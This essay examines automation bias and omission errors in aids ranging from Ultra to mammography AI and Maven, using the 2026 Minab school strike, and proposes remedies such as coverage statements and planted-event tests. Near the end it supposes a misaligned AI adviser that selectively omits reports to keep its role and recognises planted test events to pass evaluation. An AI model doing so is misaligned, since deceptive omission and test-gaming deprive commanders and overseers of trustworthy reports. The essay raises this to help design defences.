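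Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, infer from a review of such studies that more accurate aids make over-reliance more likely. But the review compared aids that were always highly accurate with aids whose accuracy varied, and the constant-accuracy routines in the 1993 experiment included one that was consistently poor. Consistency may therefore matter as much as accuracy. Ultra's coverage varied a lot, but its users could not easily tell when it changed.

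### Radiologists and the cancers that software left unmarked

Radiologists now read some X-rays with AI software that marks suspicious areas. Unlike the students, they are experts doing their own job.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Automation bias in action*, 2026) tested ten readers from the British national breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same images with a commercial AI system. The images included 40 cancers, and the AI missed 14 of them. On those 14, the readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. The round with AI always came second, but seeing the images again should have helped, if anything.

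The result shows how much weight readers gave to the absence of a mark, but not how often this would harm patients. The images included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only six healthy cases that it had correctly left unmarked, so readers who were reassured when the AI found nothing were usually wrong. In real screening, fewer than 1 per cent of mammograms contain a cancer, so the same readers would nearly always be right.

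Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), used a more balanced set of 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer. Twelve radiologists read the mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. With AI, their score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.93 to 0.97. They detected 87.2 per cent of the cancers instead of 81.7 per cent, though chance could explain that difference. They looked longer at the lesions and at less of the breast overall, 9.5 per cent instead of 11.1 per cent. Their reading time did not change significantly. These are averages, so the radiologists could still have done worse with AI on the few cancers that the software missed.

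A pilot study with chest X-rays found the opposite change in how radiologists searched. Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, showed three radiologists 180 images with boxes drawn around suspected lesions, and told them the boxes came from an AI that caught 80 per cent of lesions. With the boxes, the radiologists took about five seconds longer per image and looked at more of the lungs. But they always read with the boxes first, so they may just have been quicker on the second reading.

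Twelve of the lesions had no box, and their images had no misleading box elsewhere. One radiologist detected eight of these lesions without the boxes but only two with them. The other two radiologists did slightly better with the boxes, so the three together detected 17 out of 36 with the boxes and 20 without. The radiologist who did worse with the boxes was also by far the fastest and agreed with the boxes, or with their absence, on 95 per cent of all images. The study is too small to show how common such readers are, but an average over many radiologists could easily hide them.

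Experience only partly protects people from an aid's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct grades fell from about 80 per cent to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced. These radiologists were following a wrong suggestion, which is a different error from missing something the aid did not flag.

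The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too heavily on automation and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, while the other four all tested experts on realistic work. The use of such workers is a fair criticism of much of the earlier research, but it does not apply to Taib's study, in which experts read real mammograms.

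### Summaries by language models

A language model's summary of a document can mislead the reader by getting a fact wrong or by leaving one out. The experiments with language models described here tested only wrong information.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) reports a study in which 77 participants summarized an article, solved a quiz and planned a trip with a language model's help. Researchers instructed the model to alter eleven facts during the summary task and to stick to the errors if challenged, then counted how many ended up in people's summaries. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the participants who relied on the model most tended to skip the initial step of understanding the task and to copy whole paragraphs. Careful users read the task first and checked details. Someone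 who has not read the original cannot notice what a summary omits, so omissions would probably get past the most reliant users at least as easily as altered facts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Finding what a summary left out nearly always takes extra effort, because the reader has to go back to the source. The report's evidence that people overlook what a system fails to flag comes from older, non-AI automation in settings such as aviation.

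### Why people miss what an aid does not flag

One explanation is that an aid frees people to attend to something else. The 1993 experiment supports this, since the problem disappeared when people had nothing to do but monitor. Skitka's results fit this explanation less well. Students with the aid tracked the target no better than those without it and thought the work just as hard, so if the aid freed any attention, they did not use it on the other main task.

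People may also take the absence of a warning to mean that nothing is wrong. A radiologist could then look straight at a cancer and pass over it because the software had not marked it. Taib and colleagues favour a different explanation, "reduced search effort", as quoted in Hall's *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (2026). But on the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' rate of fixations, the brief pauses of the eye, fell only from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, or about 6 per cent. That seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the cancers they had detected before. The question remains open because the rate does not show whether they looked at the cancer itself.

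People may also feel that the machine shares responsibility for the result. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists this among the explanations Skitka's group proposed, along with mental laziness and deference to the computer as an authority. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility missed more events, with a correlation of 0.44, but they answered after the trials, and some may have been explaining their own mistakes.

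Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may just have been more careful people. Pilots also tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there. An officer who is sure that his source would have warned him might likewise remember the other evidence as more reassuring than it was.

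The clearest recent evidence about responsibility comes from trainee radiologists. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports that when a language model's estimate of a patient's risk was wrong, they changed their recommendation for treatment or follow-up to match it in 19.4 per cent of the cases they had graded correctly. They had seen what was in the image, so inattention cannot explain this. The result may not apply when an estimate is missing rather than wrong.

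None of these experiments isolates a single cause. The evidence for divided attention is strongest for operators doing several tasks at once. For radiologists, whose only task is to search the image, a false all-clear is the more likely explanation.

### Remedies and what they cost

Skitka's group tried several remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Adding a second crew member did not reduce omission errors, nor did training students to verify the aid's instructions, teaching them about both kinds of error, or adding the word "Verify" to every instruction. The "Verify" prompt failed because it appeared only when the aid had announced something. On average, students missed 1.85 of six unannounced events. Teaching them about the errors did reduce the number of false instructions they obeyed, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six.

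Warning people that an aid can be wrong has had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted images by the proportion of dark and light cells with the help of a simulated AI. On the images where the AI was wrong, warned people made errors 32 per cent of the time, unwarned people 35 per cent, and people working unaided 4 per cent. In a later phase the warning helped more, with error rates of 15 per cent for warned people and 24 per cent for unwarned people, but unaided people were wrong only 6 per cent of the time. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports a better result from telling people who search mammograms that the software makes mistakes.

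A more promising remedy is to have people reach their own judgment before they see the aid's. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested this by having students with no medical training search mammograms, one in ten of which showed a cancer. The aid marked 60 per cent of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place in 20 per cent and marked nothing in the other 20 per cent. Students who searched each image before seeing the marks missed fewer cancers overall than when the marks appeared with the image, and raised no more false alarms.

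Besides adding a step, this procedure may make the first look less thorough. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people who knew that an aid would follow searched less of the image on their first look, apparently because they expected the aid to catch what they missed. Koch's order-of-battle officer worked out German dispositions without access to Ultra, and so could not rely on it in this way.

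Developers could also set the software to mark more areas, so that it misses less. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Taib and colleagues favour reducing missed cancers because readers can dismiss false marks. Readers correctly cleared 39 per cent of healthy images with false marks when they used the AI, and 21 per cent without it. But they took 34 seconds to read images with four or more marks, against 25 seconds for images with none. The fast radiologist in Matsumoto's study dismissed false marks less easily, correctly clearing 58 per cent of such healthy images without the boxes and only 17 per cent with them.

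Remedies for users of language models have done less well, with one exception. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 people, found that showing the sources for an answer made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. But the sources cover only what the answer includes, so they don't show users what it leaves out. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested whether a language model's analysis of the evidence would help people judge an AI's predictions about income and reoffending. The analysis made no significant difference to accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people stop and think about an AI's plan. Few of the differences were significant, and people who had to examine the plan's assumptions were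 less accurate than people who received no prompt.

Hall quotes Paola Clauser, a radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, as advising each hospital to test its AI regularly on images from its own patients. Her reason is that readers used to good performance might not notice a change after a software update. Nobody has tested whether this reduces omission errors, but it would give readers a current figure for the AI's coverage. Bletchley never gave the commands such a figure for Ultra.

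### People who ignore good aids

Caution also has a downside, because people often fail to use aids that would help them. When Kunar let students choose whether to see the marks, they asked for them on only 34 per cent of images. Pesapane notes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a week after Taib's results appeared, the same journal published a study in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection rate closer to that of specialists. Radiologists who ignored the software would miss that benefit.

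Radiologists may also be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes an experiment in which a radiologist reviewed a first opinion from either an AI or another person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI as first reader (80.8 per cent against 85.0) because the AI raised more false alarms.

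Kahn and colleagues provide rare evidence about military users. In 2025 they tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age, whom they surveyed in 2022. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, and the civilians 9.0 per cent. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for other differences, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

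Both groups appeared to reject correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice is much more common than following bad advice. The figure is probably too high, because it seems to include people whose first answer was already right. The researchers say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but they counted 1,592 rounds. With 702 civilians playing five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there would be only about 1,560 rounds with advice in all, including those in which the AI agreed.

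The experiment could not test omission errors, because participants could not revise an answer unless they received advice. The cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been tested extensively (8.5 per cent of the time) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This information made almost no difference to the civilians.

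## Whether an accurate AI adviser could leave its users blind

The aids in most of these experiments monitored gauges or marked X-rays. A commander or minister might come to rely in the same way on a language model, a program that is trained on vast amounts of text and writes answers to questions. Suppose a defence ministry connects one to its files and has it write a briefing every morning. Every sentence in a briefing could be true, and the briefing could still omit the event that mattered most.

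Armed forces already use parts of such a system. US officers choose and plan strikes with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines satellite images, radar, agents' reports and other data. According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Maven also takes in material from language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which scan and summarize documents.

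### Where a report can get lost

If a border guard reports that foreign army engineers are strengthening a bridge to carry tanks, the report could be lost at any of four steps before the minister reads about it.

The guard's report must first reach a system that the adviser can read. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, cites a figure of 179 data sources feeding Maven in 2024 at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The number of sources does not show what share of the important reports they contain. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that at least two American intelligence databases have never been connected to the official target database.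 A better model will not find the guard's report if it is stored in a database like that.

The adviser must then retrieve the report. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so software usually searches the files and passes on the documents that best match the question. A minister who asks about the risk of an attack will get documents that discuss attacks, and the guard's report may rank low because it discusses a bridge. The minister's assumptions also shape the question. If Bradley's staff had asked such a system how the Sixth Panzer Army would defend the Roer, it would have returned plenty of material about the Roer.

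The model then selects what to include in its summary. Readers expect a summary to leave things out, so they won't be alarmed that it omits most of what the model read. A single report that doesn't fit the others can look like noise, as some reports from the front did to Allied staffs in 1944.

Finally the model writes the briefing. "Engineers are repairing a bridge near the border" would be true, but the tanks have gone.

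The losses compound. If reports of 60 per cent of important events reach a connected system, the search finds 90 per cent of those reports, the model selects 90 per cent of what the search finds, and the wording preserves the point 95 per cent of the time, the minister will learn of about 46 per cent of important events. Perfecting the last three steps would raise the figure only to 60 per cent. Developers who improve the model and its search could therefore report steady progress while the adviser still missed at least four in ten important events.

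Accuracy checks do not detect omissions. A tester can check each sentence of a briefing against the documents, but to count omissions, the tester needs a list of what the briefing should have contained. In one study, researchers had a language model alter eleven facts in an article. They could count the errors that reached people's summaries because they had chosen the facts themselves. They could have measured omissions in the same way by having the model delete eleven facts instead.

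Asking the model to disclose gaps in its information would help with some of these steps. The model cannot describe a report in a database it has never seen, but the system could list the databases it is connected to and the date of the latest entry in each. The search software could count the matching documents it did not pass on, and the model could list those it read but left out. It would be much harder for the model to flag where its rewording had changed the meaning, because it would first have to detect the change. A general instruction to disclose gaps would probably do little, because the model could answer the minister's question by reporting that it had searched for signs of an attack and found none.

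### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 182.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that included interviews with officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased internal review. By 2017, the school appears to have been walled off from the base and given separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had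 a website and appeared on Google Maps, but US databases still listed the site as military.

One analyst had noticed the change and logged remarks about the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw them. The Decoder adds that analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service.

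Maven's role is disputed. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said that staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. They blamed some Central Command personnel for relying too heavily on the system. Some users had expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though Torpey notes that it is not clear why. If the officials are right, these users assumed that Maven would have alerted them to any problem, much as the staffs of 1944, by Pogue's account, assumed of Ultra.

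Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. Two people who knew its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. Palantir and the officials may both be right, because software can work as designed while its users assume it performs a check that nobody has built.

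Albergotti, writing in March, blamed people. His sources, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign, said that analysts had failed to recognize changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not entered it in the database. He argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have prevented it. That may be true of an AI that somebody had told to search. But he also reports that the military had designed its AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, and the Minab compound was a fixed site that had probably been on a list for years. The system's success at finding moving targets would not have shown an officer how well it checked old ones.

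It is also unclear how much a language model contributed at Minab. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that a chatbot such as Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target, and Albergotti describes Claude's role as reading and summarizing. Heise's version is more plausible because the site was probably on the old target list. Minab is therefore better evidence about reliance on a system that combines data than about reliance on a written briefing.

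A CNN report of July 2026 weakens over-reliance as an explanation. Cohen, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings in critical databases that the intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. Commanders who ignored a warning were not misled by the lack of one. Both accounts could be true if the warnings went to people other than those who trusted Maven, or appeared in a different system, but then over-reliance would explain only part of what happened.

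Minab was primarily a case of false reporting, because the database described a school as a military site and officers acted on it. The record stayed false because an analyst's note never reached the database, which was an omission. If some users took the absence of a flag from Maven to mean that the record was sound, they also made an omission error. The Ardennes was a purer case of omission, because the Allies could be surprised there without believing anything false from Ultra.

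The Pentagon's own findings might settle some of this, but O'Connor reports that it had not released them by 26 November 2026. Officials cited by Bloomberg said in September that the report had been nearly complete for months. That month, a United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack, and that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

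Most of the evidence so far comes from anonymous sources who may have something to protect. Officials inside the review could shield their colleagues by blaming a contractor's software, much as Bradley shielded himself by blaming Ultra, and Palantir has contracts to defend. The reports of staff cuts and an unconnected database are probably the most reliable part of the story, because they embarrass nearly everyone in the Pentagon.

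### How far the comparison with Ultra holds

Minab provides some support for the idea that users assume a capable system covers more than it does. A language model that writes fluently on any subject may encourage this assumption more than Maven does. A minister who asks it a hundred questions about budgets and ministers abroad, and gets correct answers, may trust it on troop movements too, though he has tested it on easier subjects.

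There is less evidence that reliance on AI causes other skills to decline. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent in recent years, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. Neither account attributes the losses to AI. Human checks were already thin when the software arrived, and an accurate adviser could make it harder to argue for restoring them.

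An opponent who learned where an AI adviser's data came from could hide things from it without knowing how the model worked. The computer-vision models that feed Maven label possible targets in satellite and drone images, so an army that moved its equipment in ordinary lorries and kept it under roofs would give them little to label. An opponent who knew that a ministry's AI adviser used intercepted email could send important orders by courier, as Hitler did.

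If several headquarters used the same adviser, they would share its gaps. Koch's staff had worked separately, which is partly why he noticed the divisions opposite VIII Corps in December 1944 when most others explained them away. Suppose each of three headquarters has a 40 per cent chance of recognizing a warning. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one will recognize it is 78 per cent, but if all three accept the same system's judgment, it stays at 40 per cent.

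The comparison is weaker in other respects, and some of the differences favour AI. Ultra's messages came from the enemy, while a language model can invent things. Torpey describes a special operations analyst who used a chatbot that wrongly reported that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded the ship. Such inventions might keep users wary, but mostly of what the adviser tells them. An officer who checks each statement against its source can catch an invented cargo but will not find out about a ship that the briefing left out.

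When the Germans transmitted less, Ultra supplied fewer signals, and a headquarters might have noticed. A language model can write a two-page briefing every morning even if half its data sources failed overnight. But a drop in signals was a weak warning, since most of Ultra's users seem not to have noticed the loss of the main army key. Software can easily warn a language model's readers by counting the documents from each source and printing the figures at the top of the briefing.

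AI's greatest advantage is that it can read everything it has access to. An AI could have collated the G-2 reports of 1944 overnight, in time to act on them. It could also search for evidence against its own conclusion as often as anyone asked. Secrecy and habit kept Ultra apart from much of the other evidence, while Maven was built to combine sources. An AI with wide access should therefore miss less than Ultra did. But if one system reads the intercepts, patrol reports and prisoners' statements and writes the only summary of them, the commander no longer has a separate opinion to compare it with, even though the sources are still independent.

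A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, could choose what to leave out, which Ultra could not. The Germans decided what to send by radio, but except in their deceptions they did not choose it for Allied readers. A model with the goal of keeping its current role might omit reports that reflected badly on it, even if every sentence it wrote passed a check for accuracy. Its omissions would be concentrated on the events it had a reason to hide, so its average miss rate would be as misleading as Ultra's record against armies on the move was for the Ardennes. Nothing in the reporting on Minab suggests that the software deliberately withheld anything, and O'Connor cites former officials who think the AI systems in the war largely performed as programmed.

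### What remedies would have to achieve

The *Sixta History* advised telling the staffs about gaps in coverage, and an AI adviser could do so automatically. The statement is useful only if it changes what the reader concludes from a lack of reports. "No reports of troop movements in the south" would have to become something like "no reports, but the last satellite image of the south is nine days old and the border police database is not connected." At Minab, somebody might have looked again if a note beside the recommendation had given the age of the site's imagery, which was about seven years old.

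It might also have changed nothing. If CNN is right, commanders had such warnings and went ahead, perhaps partly because the warnings were common. The Decoder reports that American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. If a large share of the records on Iran were that old, a warning about age would have applied to hundreds of sites besides Minab, and heeding it would have meant abandoning much of the first day's list. The students in the flight simulator also knew that their aid had gaps and still missed events. A statement of coverage probably needs a rule attached, for example that nobody may approve a target based on an image more than a year old.

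An independent estimate requires someone to judge the question before seeing the AI's answer, using evidence the AI has not filtered. A second AI model may not provide one. If it reads the same files through the same search, it will miss whatever the search missed, however different the model is.

The human checks before the Minab strike seem to have lacked this independence. Albergotti explains that people normally review a target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they send it for a detailed computer comparison of old and new images. But he writes that without this comparison, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to suspect an anomaly. The best check for change was therefore likely to be used only if someone already suspected a change.

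Time is the usual objection to independent checks. The Americans hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. But at ten minutes per target, comparing a current image with the record for 1,000 targets would have taken about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 people. Much of the list was old, so they could have done this before the war. Those 21 people would have outnumbered the Pentagon's remaining civilian-harm staff, which suggests that it lacked people more than time.

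Current doctrine does not appear to require target vetting, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder describes vetting as optional and reports that it is unclear whether Central Command ordered it for Minab. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

Testers could plant invented but realistic events in the raw data and count how many appear in the briefing. This would give the adviser a measured miss rate, which Ultra never had. The table applies when the planted events are equally hard to detect and the adviser reports all of them. The middle column gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible after that result. An adviser with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5 per cent chance of reporting every planted event.

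| Planted events, all reported | Highest plausible miss rate | Chance of a perfect score if the adviser misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% |
| 10 | 26% | 35% |
| 30 | just under 10% | 4% |
| 100 | 3% | under 0.01% |

A few tests are enough to expose a very poor adviser, but it takes far more to show that a good adviser is very good. If testers plant five events and require the adviser to catch at least three, an adviser that catches 90 per cent of events will pass 99 per cent of the time, and one that catches 20 per cent will pass only 6 per cent of the time.

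The testers must plant the events where real ones would first appear. If they hand the model a set of documents and ask for a summary, they will measure how it selects and words information, but not what it can access or how well it searches. Putting false notes about schools into the main target database would not have revealed the problem at Minab. The testers would have had to enter a note in the unconnected system that the analyst used in 2019 and check whether it ever appeared in the output. They also need to remove each invented event before anyone acts on it, which could be a serious danger when the system recommends strikes.

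The hardest part is making the planted events resemble what an enemy would do. Testers can plant only what they can imagine, and the German preparations in the Eifel would have been hard to invent. A misaligned model might also recognize the planted events and report them faithfully while still hiding others. To make the tests harder to recognize, testers could base them on real events that the enemy had concealed and that became known later.

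They could also count the real misses by checking after every surprise whether the adviser had the information. Larry Lewis, who founded the Center for Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence at the Center for Naval Analyses, told Newsweek that the biggest risk is "about whether anyone checks the answer afterwards." The Pentagon has a similar procedure, in which analysts assess the damage from a strike in three stages and review all the relevant imagery and intelligence in the third. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage for Minab, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

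Officials may have had another reason to avoid counting an adviser's misses. In 2025 a third-stage assessment showed that American strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, despite President Trump's claim. The assessment angered the White House, and the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency later lost his job. People who expect such a reaction will be reluctant to keep that count. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary for Foreign Policy in Focus, argues that after grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, accept an independent audit and explain publicly what happened. The Pentagon had made Maven a program of record in March, which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding.

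Keeping other sources staffed means there are people who can notice what the adviser misses. Officials cited by Bloomberg described American human intelligence from southern Iran as thin, so there may have been nobody on the ground to report that the compound held a school. Such people are expensive, and most of what they report will duplicate what the adviser provides, especially if the adviser is good. A finance ministry that judged them by how much they added in an ordinary year would cut them. A better measure would be how often they reported something important that the adviser had left out, which could also be estimated using planted events.

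Some defence planners hope that more AI will do this work. According to The Decoder, targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person for review. This would probably have worked with little effort for a school with its own website, but it would not help with a site that the public maps also get wrong.

Staff can only help if their reports reach the people who act on them. Seven years before the strike, the analyst who spotted the changes at Minab did the job that human sources are kept for. More analysts would have written more notes in the same unconnected system. The note should have been enough to suspend the target until somebody resolved the contradiction, and the people planning the strike needed to know it existed.
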